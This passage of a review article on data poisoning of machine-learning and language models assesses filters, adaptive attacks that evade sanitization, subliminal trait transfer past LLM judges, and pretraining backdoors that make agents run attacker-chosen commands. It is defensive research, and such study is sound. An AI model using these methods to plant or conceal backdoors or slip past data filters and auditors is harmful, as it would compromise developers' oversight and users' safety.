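where $x_i$ is the record's input value, adjusted for any other variables, and $r_i$ is its distance from the fitted line. The sum at the bottom covers only the remaining records, so it shrinks with every deletion, and this magnifies the effect of the others. Influence scores ignore the shrinkage.

The algorithm by Konrad and Kuschnig provably finds the $k$ records whose deletion would change the result most. It starts from a guess $\eta$ at the largest possible change, gives every record the score $x_ir_i+\eta x_i^2$ and selects the $k$ highest. It then calculates the change that deleting these records would cause, uses that as the next guess, and repeats until the selection stays the same. Each round takes time proportional to the number of records, whereas checking every set of 10 out of 100 would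 take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. The guarantee covers only results with a particular ratio form, so testers of neural networks have to rely on approximations, which are often inaccurate for whole sets of records.

*Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) proves that ordinary least-squares regression is stable if the deleted records are a very small fraction of the dataset and the data meet mild regularity conditions. However, a coefficient close to zero can still change sign, which may be enough for an adversary to change a decision that depends on the sign.

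### Two recent filters

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared filters for datasets of images paired with text, which developers use to train models that connect the two. Their own filter, also called TraceGuard, is based on the idea that a small number of tampered records can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction. This may leave traces in the dataset, such as the same phrase recurring under pictures that have little else in common, or a record whose image resembles one group of records while its text resembles another. TraceGuard measures six such features with ready-made image and text models and looks for records that rank near the top on several of them. It works out from the data how many records to remove, so the defender doesn't have to guess how many the adversary has tampered with.

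Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard caught an average of 98.44% of the tampered records, with a false positive rate of 5.38%. The strongest competitor, VDC, uses existing models to check whether images match their text. It caught 46.90% and had a false positive rate of 23.04%.

When Li and colleagues trained models on the filtered data, the attacks' success measure was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks and at most 10% for 17. TraceGuard reduced the success rate of one attack, BadCLIP++, to 4.2%, while removing the same number of records at random left it above 87%, so the choice of records mattered. TraceGuard also caught every tampered record from another attack, CorruptEncoder. This counts towards the average of 98.44% but made little difference, because the attack had succeeded only 0.02% of the time with no defence.

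A high detection rate also failed to stop an attack called ToxicTextCLIP. TraceGuard caught 91% of the tampered records, but the attack's success rate was 93.1% before retraining and 94.0% after. In a separate run, removing every tampered record lowered the success rate to 1.55%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed must have been enough to sustain the attack.

TraceGuard also has trouble with small attacks. In further tests with BadCLIP++, it missed the tampered records at all four tested rates below 5%. Attacks on web-scale data would probably involve rates much lower than 5%, so the average of 98.44% is little guide to how well TraceGuard would detect them. On untampered collections, the filter still removed 5% to 10% of the records when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from several.

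The filter in *SAGE* starts from a few records somebody has already checked. In the main test these are 22 images, with two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two tampered ones. A network trained on a different dataset converts each image into a list of numbers, and the filter uses these to measure how similar two images are. Each candidate $i$ then gets a suspicion score, which is a weighted vote of the verified images:

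$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the candidate and verified image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 if that image is tampered and 0 if it is clean, and $\tau$ determines how much more weight the most similar images get. The filter removes the candidate if the score is at least 0.5. Clean examples outnumber tampered ones by ten to one, so the filter removes a candidate only if the average tampered example has at least ten times the weight of the average clean one.

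The experimenters tested the filter on three attacks, feature collision, bullseye polytope and Witches' Brew, each with 500 tampered images among 50,000. The filter caught at least 480 of the tampered images on average and removed between 769 and 995 images in total. With the filter, at most 5% of attacks succeeded in any setting. In one test of Witches' Brew, the older filter EPIC also held the attack's success rate to 5%, but it removed 20,174 images, while the new filter removed 897. Accuracy in that test was 94.9% without a defence, 89.9% with the new filter and 87.9% with EPIC.

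With only 20 trials per setting, even 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. The filter was also less effective against four clean-label backdoors, whose success rates fell from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Another filter, FLARE, reduced them to about 10% or less, but models trained on the data it filtered were right only 46% to 55% of the time.

The filter's main advantage over its rivals is its two tampered examples from the attack it has to find, which a real defender might struggle to obtain. *SAGE* cites an earlier experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of images with this kind of tampering. If an adversary has altered 1% of a dataset and inspectors recognise 14% of the altered images, they would have to look at about 1,400 images to find two. An investigation after a known incident might find examples faster. The clean examples also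 need to be chosen carefully. When the experimenters drew them at random instead of taking two from each class, the filter discarded about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

### How much depends on the choice of attacks and data

A test with fixed attacks shows which defence does better against those attacks on those data, and a different list of attacks can give a very different result. The TraceGuard comparison included CLIPScore, a filter that simply measures how well a text matches its image. CLIPScore caught more than 93% of the tampered records in six of the 19 attacks and less than 27% in each of the other 13. Its average across all 19 was 36.5%, but on those six alone it would have been 97.5%, almost level with TraceGuard's 98.3%.

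Published experiments use a fairly narrow range of datasets and attacks. Abad and colleagues reviewed backdoor defences and found that over 73% had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the attacks changed the labels, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021.

Their own experiments, about 3,000 in total, show that a defence's ranking on one dataset may be a poor guide to its ranking on another. The defences NAD and PDB gave the best overall results on MNIST and did well on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On ImageNet-1K, NAD severely damaged the model's accuracy and PDB failed to finish within the time limit. Meta-Sift left an accuracy of about 13% on CIFAR-100 even when there was no attack, but on ImageNet-1K it was the only defence that kept attack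 success rates at or below 1% while preserving reasonable accuracy, between about 66% and 80%. *SAGE* used Meta-Sift in a slightly different way on CIFAR-10, where it caught at most 21% of the tampered images.

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which probably made some of them look worse than they are. But a company with a new dataset and no known attack to tune against would have little choice but to do the same. A defence built for sophisticated attacks may also fail against crude ones. On CIFAR-100, compatibility clustering left BadNets, the original backdoor attack, which puts a patch in the corner of an image, with a success rate of 93.8%. Even a defence that does well against every attack on a published list may fail against one that isn't on it.

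## Tests in which one side knows the other's method

A determined adversary would first find out how a defence works and then plan around it, which tests with fixed attacks leave out. Suppose a firm protects its spam filter by deleting training messages that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. This rule would catch a hundred strange messages that all differ from one another. But a test with only those messages would not reveal that an adversary who knows the rule can get them all through by sending each one six times, so that every copy has five identical neighbours.

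Such an adaptive attack is therefore the proper test of a claim of security. A claim that a filter keeps a model safe covers all adversaries within some budget, including those who have read about the filter. One successful adaptive attack refutes the claim, but how much a failed attack supports it depends on the tester's skill and effort, because a better attack may exist.

Testers also do the opposite and give the defender inside information. An oracle defence might have a full description of the attack, examples of tampered records, or a clean version of the dataset for comparison. Real defenders rarely have such help, so success shows only that the tampering leaves traces that somebody could find. Failure is more informative, because a filter that misses tampered records despite a full description of the attack is unlikely to find them without one.

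### The most harmful data that a filter lets through

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) was the first systematic study of adversaries who plan for data filters. The attacks target linear classifiers. The adversary knows the clean training set, the test set and the training method, and can add 3% as many records as the clean set contains. The defender scores every record with a filter, removes the most suspicious 5% of each class and trains on the rest.

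The adversary's problem is to do as much harm as possible with records that pass the filter:

$$\max_{D_p}\ L(\hat\theta;D_{\text{test}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_p\subseteq F,\quad |D_p|=0.03\,|D_c|$$

Here $D_p$ is the set of tampered records, $D_c$ is the clean training set, and $F$ contains every possible record that the filter would accept. $L$ measures how badly the model $\hat\theta$, trained on the clean and tampered records together, does on the test set. Solving this exactly is impractical, because every change to the tampered records changes the trained model, so Koh and colleagues developed three approximate methods. They tried their attacks against five filters:

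| Filter | Records it removes |
|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Those far from the average of their class, measured only along the line between the two class averages |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on the whole dataset fits worst |
| SVD | Those that don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data |
| k-NN | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

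A tight group of tampered records tends to get past the k-NN, SVD and loss filters. Every record in the group has close neighbours, the group may be large enough to count as one of the main patterns in the data, and a model that fits one of its records fits them all. Koh and colleagues proved that grouping the records doesn't have to make them less harmful. For two common kinds of linear classifier, copies of two records, one in each class, can have the same effect as any larger variety of tampered records. The proof assumes that the region of acceptable records is fixed and has no dents or holes. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but an attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

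The L2 and slab filters are harder to evade with a group of poisoned records, because they depend on class averages, which 3% of the records can barely move. Because the averages are so stable, the adversary can also work out in advance which records the filters will accept, and search among those.

Evading the loss filter takes an extra step, because the filter's scores depend on a model that the tampered records have influenced. Two of the three methods start by choosing a "decoy", a bad model that the adversary wants the defender to train. The adversary then looks for records that push training towards the decoy and that the decoy fits well. If the attack works, the defender's model resembles the decoy, so the tampered records don't look like errors.

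The table gives the share of test cases that the classifier got wrong, with whichever of the five filters protected it best:

| Dataset | Clean records | Tampered records | Error without tampering | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 124 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 750 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogs and fish (photographs) | 1,800 | 54 | 1.3% | about 8% |
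| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 390 | 0.7% | little change |

Earlier attacks did much less harm against these filters. The strongest of the three methods improves on a 2017 attack that had no decoy. When Koh and colleagues ran the older attack on the Enron data, with some of their other improvements added, the loss filter held the error to 10.0%. Testing only that attack would have made the loss filter look much safer than it was. The fastest of the new methods needed only 27 seconds on two processor cores to find an attack that raised the error on Enron to 17%.

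The damage on Enron, about 21 percentage points, is far more than tampering with 3% of the data has to cause. According to Koh and colleagues, a learner that directly minimised its number of mistakes would lose at most about 3 points, at least on its training data. That loss is close to the theoretical limits for the best possible learners. But minimising mistakes directly is computationally hard, so ordinary training minimises a substitute measure of error that grows without limit as a record fits worse, which gives a few extreme records a lot of influence. Filters are supposed to remove such records, but the attack succeeds by using records just ordinary enough to pass them.

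An informed adversary doesn't always win. The new attack failed on the digits, as expected from an earlier proof that the L2 and slab filters together limit the damage on this dataset when the budget is small. The protection depends on the budget, since another attack, with tampered records equal to 30% of the clean ones, had raised the error on the same digits by 39 points. Koh and colleagues suspect that text is easier to attack because it has more features and its classes are less cleanly separated, but they leave the question open.

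The adversary in these tests has information that a real one might lack. When the defender trained the Enron classifier differently from how the adversary expected, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, although the attacks stayed effective against the other four filters. The tests also leave out human readers, who might well notice a tampered email, since it is generated as a list of word counts that may not correspond to any grammatical message. The results cover only linear classifiers, for which training reliably finds the best fit. With a neural network, an attack that works with one random seed might fail with another.

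### Trading harm against stealth

An adversary who doesn't know which defence is in use can still try to avoid detection. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied this case for regression models, which predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Their adversary knows the training data and the model but not the defence, so the attack isn't adaptive in the strict sense. An adversary who did know the defence could presumably do at least as much harm.

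The adversary chooses tampered records that maximise

$$\alpha\times\text{harm}-(1-\alpha)\times\text{detectability}$$

where harm is the model's error on clean data, and both terms are rescaled to make them comparable. With $\alpha=1$ the adversary cares only about harm, and with $\alpha=0.1$ mostly about stealth. To measure detectability, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues take the line that best fits the clean data and draw two parallel lines, one standard deviation above it and one below. Detectability is lowest for records that lie on one of these two lines. A stealthy record is thus at the edge of the normal scatter, where many genuine records also lie, but enough such records on one side will pull the fitted line towards them.

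They tested three established defences on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. TRIM trains a model, keeps the records that fit it best, and repeats this until the selection settles. Huber regression keeps every record but gives less weight to those far from the line. SEVER removes records that would pull the model's parameters unusually hard in some direction. The score for each defence is its gain:

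$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{error}_{\text{no defence}}-\text{error}_{\text{with defence}}}{\text{error}_{\text{no defence}}}\times100\%$$

If a defence raises the error from 0.10 to 0.12, its gain is −20%, and the user would have been better off without it.

When the adversary mostly wanted stealth ($\alpha=0.1$), most of the defences had a negative gain. Even against attacks designed without regard to stealth, some defences helped only when tampered records made up less than about 15% of the data. Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except the appliances data. With neural networks, most defences again failed against stealthy attacks, and on the loan data they did worse overall than with linear models.

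A defence can do harm by removing the wrong records. TRIM relies on tampered records fitting badly, but once they have pulled the fitted line towards themselves, genuine records on the other side may fit worse than they do. In one artificial example, TRIM deleted several genuine records and none of the tampered ones. In another, TRIM was given the exact number of tampered records, which no real defender would know, and still began to miss some when they reached about 24% of the data.

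The error can be small even when the gain is negative. Stealth weakens the attack, so the error without a defence is smaller at $\alpha=0.1$ than at $\alpha=1$, and it may stay small even if a defence increases it by a fifth. Some of the budgets are also much larger than the 3% that Koh and colleagues allowed. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify them by arguing that training data often come from many sensors of the same make, so an adversary who can break into one can break into the others with little extra effort. This argument is plausible for a factory, but less so for a dataset with thousands of unrelated contributors.

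They also propose their own defence, BayesClean, which fits a model that estimates how uncertain its predictions are and removes records that fall too far outside the expected range. The defender doesn't have to guess how many records have been tampered with. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the data had been tampered with, including against stealthy attacks. But the experiments used the same attack on every defence, and none involved an adversary who had planned for BayesClean. Its results are therefore weaker evidence of security than a good score against an adaptive attack would be.

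### A filter with a full description of the attack

*Phantom Transfer* gives the defender the advantage instead. Its attack, also called Phantom Transfer, builds on subliminal learning, in which a language model acquires a trait from another model by training on text unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that strings of numbers written by a model fond of owls could pass this fondness to a second model, but the effect nearly vanished when the models came from different families.

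Draganov and colleagues used ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers, and the trait then passed between model families too. They had a "teacher" model answer instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000, and told it to be brief and to love a target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Then they removed every answer that seemed to reveal the target. They used about 100 search patterns per target to catch obvious references, and the UK patterns included "lovely" and "splendid" as well as "Parliament" and "sterling". A language model, GPT-5.1-mini, then rated each remaining answer three times for signs of the sentiment, and they excluded any answer with a rating above zero. The remaining data looks like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, the teacher told to love the UK answered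 "59°".

They trained four student models on these answers: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemma-3 and the open model OLMo-2. With Gemma-3 as the teacher, the students named the target in 51% of their answers to questions about their favourite religion, president, leader or country, compared with 0.25% for the clean controls. Success ranged from 2% for Stalin in OLMo-2 to 92% for Reagan in Gemma-3.

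The paper's 11 data-level defences include the dummy, which removes a random 10% of the records. The main tests cover the dummy and five real defences. Two of the five are versions of a word-frequency filter, which removes records containing words that are much more common in the tested dataset than in a reference dataset. The basic version uses the original Alpaca as the reference, and the oracle version uses the clean control, which differs from the tested dataset only in the tampering. Another two use GPT-5.1-mini as a judge. The basic judge looks through 1,000 records for suspicious themes and then removes records that match them, while the oracle judge works from a description of the target, the method and the signs to look for. In the fifth defence, GPT-5.1-mini paraphrases every answer.

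Draganov and colleagues first tried these filters on older attacks, to check that they could catch tampered records at all before testing them on Phantom Transfer. Both basic filters caught every tampered record in a dataset with an invented trigger word. Both oracle filters did the same for a dataset that gives a model the persona of Hitler. On another dataset, about Israeli dishes, the oracle judge caught every tampered record, while the oracle word filter caught none.

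The hardest check reconstructed an attack in which the model answers multiple-choice questions only with the name of a flower, and each flower stands for one of the four answers. The judge, in this case GPT-5, had the code book. It removed all 1,035 coded records and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones mixed in with them. This shows that the judge can recognise a hidden message when told what to look for, but not that it would have cracked the code alone.

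On the new datasets, written by Gemma-3, the same methods caught very little. The success rates in this table are averages over the four targets and four students:

| Defence | Tampered records caught | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
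| Judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | – | 36% |

Every filter caught less than 6% of the tampered records. The basic word filter removed 3.6% of clean records, only slightly lower than its rate for tampered ones, and the basic judge removed 7.8% of clean records, which was higher than its rate for tampered ones. The word filter mostly reacted to features such as the formatting of computer code. The oracle judge found records with some connection to the target, such as a condolence in the UK dataset that began "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a list of party supplies that included "bin liners".

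The way the adversary prepared the data helps explain the oracle judge's failure. The adversary had already used the defender's own judge, GPT-5.1-mini, to vet the same records three times, with an explanation of how such attacks work. This removed the records that the model could easily recognise. In this respect the adversary was informed too. A different judge might have found more.

Single results in these tests are noisy. The difference between 51% and 56% is probably chance, since random removal is very unlikely to have strengthened the attack. The experimenters also kept a broader score that accepts related answers, such as Christianity for Catholicism. This score should never be lower than the narrow one, but in one run the broader score was 64% and the narrow score 78%, presumably because they asked the questions again. The oracle judge does seem to have a real but small effect,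 since the attack did worse after the judge than after random removal in 14 of the 16 combinations of target and student.

Paraphrasing had a larger effect, lowering the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations and removing about a third of the attack's success on average. For Reagan in GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate was 24% after paraphrasing and 78% after random removal. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing, though a success rate of 36% is still far above the 0.25% of the clean controls. They suggest that models learn similar associations from their pretraining data, so subtle choices of wording and framing point to the target in many models. Some of these choices would survive a paraphrase. They have in mind associations like the one a judge made between "bin liners" and British English, but nobody has identified the features that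 carry the trait.

### One success for a trained classifier

The other five defences were tested with only one student model, GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them (activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest) turn each record into a list of numbers and look for records that differ from the rest. After these filters were applied, the attack succeeded between 30% and 82% of the time, about as often as after random removal.

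This is a weak test of those four filters, because every record in the datasets came from the tampering teacher. A method that looks for an unusual minority has little to find when there is no clean majority. The filters might do better on a mostly clean dataset, though the attack would also be weaker.

The last defence used a classifier that Draganov and colleagues trained on examples of the attack itself. They used 12,000 records from each of five datasets, the clean one and the four tampered ones, to train it to predict which dataset a new record came from. It was right 30% or 40% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 20% for random guessing. The defence then discarded every record that the classifier didn't label as clean.

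| Target | Records left | Success after random removal | Success after the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 11,965 | 66% | 34% |
| Reagan | 7,549 | 78% | 56% |
| Stalin | 9,346 | 59% | 0% |
| UK | 4,266 | 36% | 36% |

The defence stopped the attack for Stalin but left it unchanged for the UK. The amount of data removed can't alone explain the difference, because the UK dataset ended up less than half the size of the Stalin one. A more likely reason is that the classifier was best at recognising the Stalin records. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 0% for Stalin might not recur.

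The classifier's accuracy of 40%, where chance is 20%, is too low to judge individual records reliably, but it means that the records do carry a signal. Averaged over thousands of records, even a weak signal should be enough to tell a tampered dataset from a clean one, provided that the defender has examples of the same attack. The oracle tests therefore show that these methods can't reliably clean the dataset by sorting good records from bad, but not that Phantom Transfer is undetectable. Other work has also found limits to judging records one at a time, because variations that look harmless in each record can carry information across many records.

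A defender who knew that a dataset had been tampered with could discard it, which is often easier than repairing it. In practice, this depends on the defender having a reason to check. Human reviewers might prompt a check, but the study didn't test any. The experimenters say only that the samples looked benign to them.

The results also may not apply to attacks that plant other kinds of trait. Every test of a defence used a preference, which many ordinary answers can express faintly. An attack that teaches a model to write insecure code might have to include code that a judge can recognise. The experimenters did get another model, Llama-3.1-8B, to claim that it was conscious in 56% of test answers, compared with 16% after clean training, but they didn't test whether a filter could prevent this. All the datasets consisted of very short answers. Longer ones would give the teacher more opportunity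 to express the preference and the judge more text to examine.

### Questioning the trained models

Draganov and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could notice the result after training. They used one set of models that favoured Reagan and another with a backdoor that made them favour Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned. Half of the 50,000 training records for the backdoor were clean. The backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing.

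One audit used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the suspect model and another scores the conversation. On a scale from 0 to 10 for whether something needs attention, the four pro-Reagan models scored between 6.2 and 7.8, and an untampered Gemma-3 scored 6.4. When instructed to look specifically for favouritism, Petri gave the four models scores between 4.0 and 6.4 and the untampered model 4.5. An auditor couldn't have reliably told the tampered models from the untampered one by these scores.

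Simpler audits did better. In one, the auditors asked questions such as "What's your favorite thing?" In another, possible only with open models, they wrote the beginning of the model's answer, for instance "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. GPT-5 then judged whether something was off:

| Model | Questions: preference | Questions: backdoor | Prewritten openings: preference | Prewritten openings: backdoor |
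|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% | – | – |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Untampered Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

Direct questioning detected a problem in every model with the plain preference, which no data filter had done. It less often identified what the problem was. The judge's explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of cases for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3 and none for the other two models. For the backdoored models, no explanation mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

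These percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten trials each. The untampered model's rate on direct questions was 30% in one set of tests and 10% in the other. That model is also a loose control for the three students that aren't Gemma-3, and a clean control for each student would have been stricter.

The audits also differ from the filter tests in what the auditor knew. The oracle judge had a description of the target, whereas none of the direct questions or prewritten openings mentioned Reagan. A fully informed auditor could have put the trigger into the question and watched the preference appear. An auditor without that knowledge has to find the trigger first, as scanners for finished models try to do.

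## Language models trained on tampered data

Anyone testing a defence for a language model's training data has to decide how many tampered records to include in the test. Experiments that train models on tampered data without a defence help to set that number. They also show whether a developer needs a separate defence at all, because clean data in later stages of training might undo the damage.

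### 250 documents in pretraining

Souly and colleagues based their finding about 250 documents on 72 models that they pretrained from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 tampered documents at random through the corpus, and they trained every version with three random seeds.

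The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose it because a tester can measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is harder to study at that stage, because a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse gives harmful answers anyway. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens, to which a model gives the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, this is

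$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The testers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50. With 250 tampered documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The testers didn't try any number in between, so the threshold could be anywhere from 101 to 250.

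The larger models learned the backdoor after about the same number of tampered documents as the smaller ones, even though they had trained on far more clean text by then. A second experiment, with the backdoor that switches the model's language to German, gave the same result when the tampered share varied from 0.1% to 5%. However, the attack needed more tampered records when many of them fell into the same training batch, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on tampered data.

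Souly and colleagues then repeated the test in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records. The formula they fitted to the results is

$$\text{ASR}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of tampered records. To keep the success rate constant, $0.86^{\beta}\ln n$ has to stay constant, so making the dataset a hundred times larger, from 1,000 to 100,000 records, raises the number of tampered records needed by only three or four. Other formulas might fit about as well, but the weak effect of dataset size is also visible in the raw results for another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. There the language-switching attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 tampered records, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records.

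The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, mattered much more. With 1,000 records, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of tampered records needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A tester who uses a lower learning rate than the developer will therefore overestimate how many tampered records an attack needs.

### What further clean training does

Clean training weakened these backdoors, but at very different speeds. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly. Every version started with a success rate near 100%, but the rate of fading depended on how they had spread the tampered records through the earlier batches. The backdoor also became more precise as it faded, since the models soon stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. A short period of clean training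 can therefore leave a weaker backdoor that a tester is less likely to find by chance. In fine-tuning, 100,000 clean records after the tampered ones brought the success rate close to zero.

Training against the planted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues trained models that switched to German at the trigger to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. But developers can only do this for behaviour that somebody has thought of. Ordinary safety training covers harmful requests, so it might remove a backdoor that makes a model comply with them, but it wouldn't normally include examples that teach a model not to switch to German.

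### An agent poisoned only in pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor could survive the whole process of building an agent, a model that operates a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on a corpus of 100 billion tokens, after tampering with 0.1% of it (roughly 500,000 documents). Later training used only clean data, starting with example conversations and tool use, then preference data, then practice on automatically marked command-line tasks.

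They tried two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to put where the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary string that can occur in the user's own request, so the attacker needn't do anything after the model's release. The testers gave each finished agent about 1,000 prompts with the trigger, made 32 attempts at each, and counted a prompt as a success for the attack if the command appeared at least once:

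| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate with the ordinary string was 92.0% after the example conversations, 91.3% after the preference data and 92.7% at the end. The rate had been low straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The backdoor appeared once the first stage of clean training had taught it that format, so a safety check before that stage could have missed it.

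Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the tampering either. The tampered models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean control. The tampered models issued the planted command in at most 0.06% of attempts on requests without the trigger, and the clean models never issued it.

The 92.7% figure allows 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 8% per attempt would be enough to produce it, though the true average is higher if some prompts are easier to attack than others. The budget of 500,000 documents is also very large. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for planted web comments, an adversary would have to try about 380 million pages to get that many documents into a corpus.

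Hu and colleagues tested smaller budgets on the largest model, using the rare string and a single seed, and the backdoor almost disappeared. That seed gave 20.0% at the full budget, about twice the average over three seeds. The rate fell to 0.8% with a tenth of the budget and was 1.4% with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, compared with 0% when the trigger was absent. They did not test the ordinary string at these budgets, so nobody knows how much of its 92.7% rate would remain.

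The results also depend on how the attacker writes the tampered documents. Hu and colleagues compared two styles. With the ordinary string in the largest model, the first gave 92.7% and the second 3.2%. Testing only the second would have suggested that clean post-training removes nearly all of the damage.

### Tampering with preference data

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tests 22 language models trained on tampered preference data, which consists of pairs of a better and a worse answer. In four of its eight scenarios, the attacker wants the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when a trigger appears, and adds such a mention to the better answer in 3% of the pairs. In the other four, the attacker wants the trigger to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions, and swaps the better and worse answers in 5% of the pairs.

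For the first group, the score is the difference between two frequencies:

$$\text{attack success}=f_{\text{tampered model, with trigger}}-f_{\text{clean model}}$$

where $f$ is how often the name appears. Averaged over the four names, the score ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Even within one model it varied a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B scored 47 for Trump and less than 1 for immigration. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others, so the steady rise with size that Hu and colleagues found isn't a general rule. Hughes and colleagues also found no consistent pattern. Their backdoors against refusal worked well in models with 8 and 12 billion parameters and poorly in those with 4 billion or fewer, but several of their other backdoors worked in the small models.

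Much of the variation may come from the choice of trigger. Llama-3-8B scored 5.6 for Tesla with the benchmark's standard trigger and 96.6 with another. A low score in the main results is therefore weak evidence that a model resists tampering. A backdoor can also respond to triggers that don't appear in the tampered data. When Fu and colleagues used the years 2024 and 2025 as triggers and put 2022 and 2023 on clean records, the model's answers were also much less helpful for 2026 and 2027. Searching the dataset for trigger dates would have missed those two years.

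Fu and colleagues also varied the tampered share $r$ from 0.01% to 5%, and found that the logarithm of a name's frequency rises in a straight line with $r$. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B the fitted line is

$$\ln f=143.37\,r-7.41$$

They conclude that even a minimal amount of tampered data can substantially change a model's behaviour, but the formula suggests that tampering with 0.1% of the records would raise the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%. Tampering with 3% would raise it to 4.5%. The dataset stayed the same size throughout, so these results can't distinguish the effect of the share of tampered records from the effect of their number.

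A model can learn a preference from tampered data without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the same method, with 10% of the pairs tampered, to give models a negative stance towards AI. The experimenters measured whether a model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative, and also examined what it wrote when answering new prompts. The preference carried over only partly into the written answers. Testers should therefore score what the model writes, since probabilities alone can exaggerate an attack's effect.

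### Tampering with instruction data

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, studied an attack on instruction data in which the task itself, rather than a special trigger, activates the backdoor. In the main test, the attacker wants a model to include some name, place, animal or year in every poem it writes, while behaving normally on other tasks. The researchers added 10 tampered poems to 1,000 clean examples from 20 other tasks and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

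On average the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time. In 11 of the 12 models, at least one of the 16 versions of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. The unwanted words appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point. The success rate counts every appearance of the word, without subtracting how often a clean model would use it, so it may be somewhat too high for words that are common in poems, such as "birds". On two story-writing tasks the averages were lower, at 22.0% and 12.3%.

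The content of each tampered record mattered as much as the number of records. Mentioning the name five times in each tampered poem roughly doubled the success rate compared with mentioning it once. The models also generalised beyond the years in the tampered data. When the tampered poems contained seven different years, the models used 39 on average, so a filter that blocked the seven known years would have missed most of the effect.

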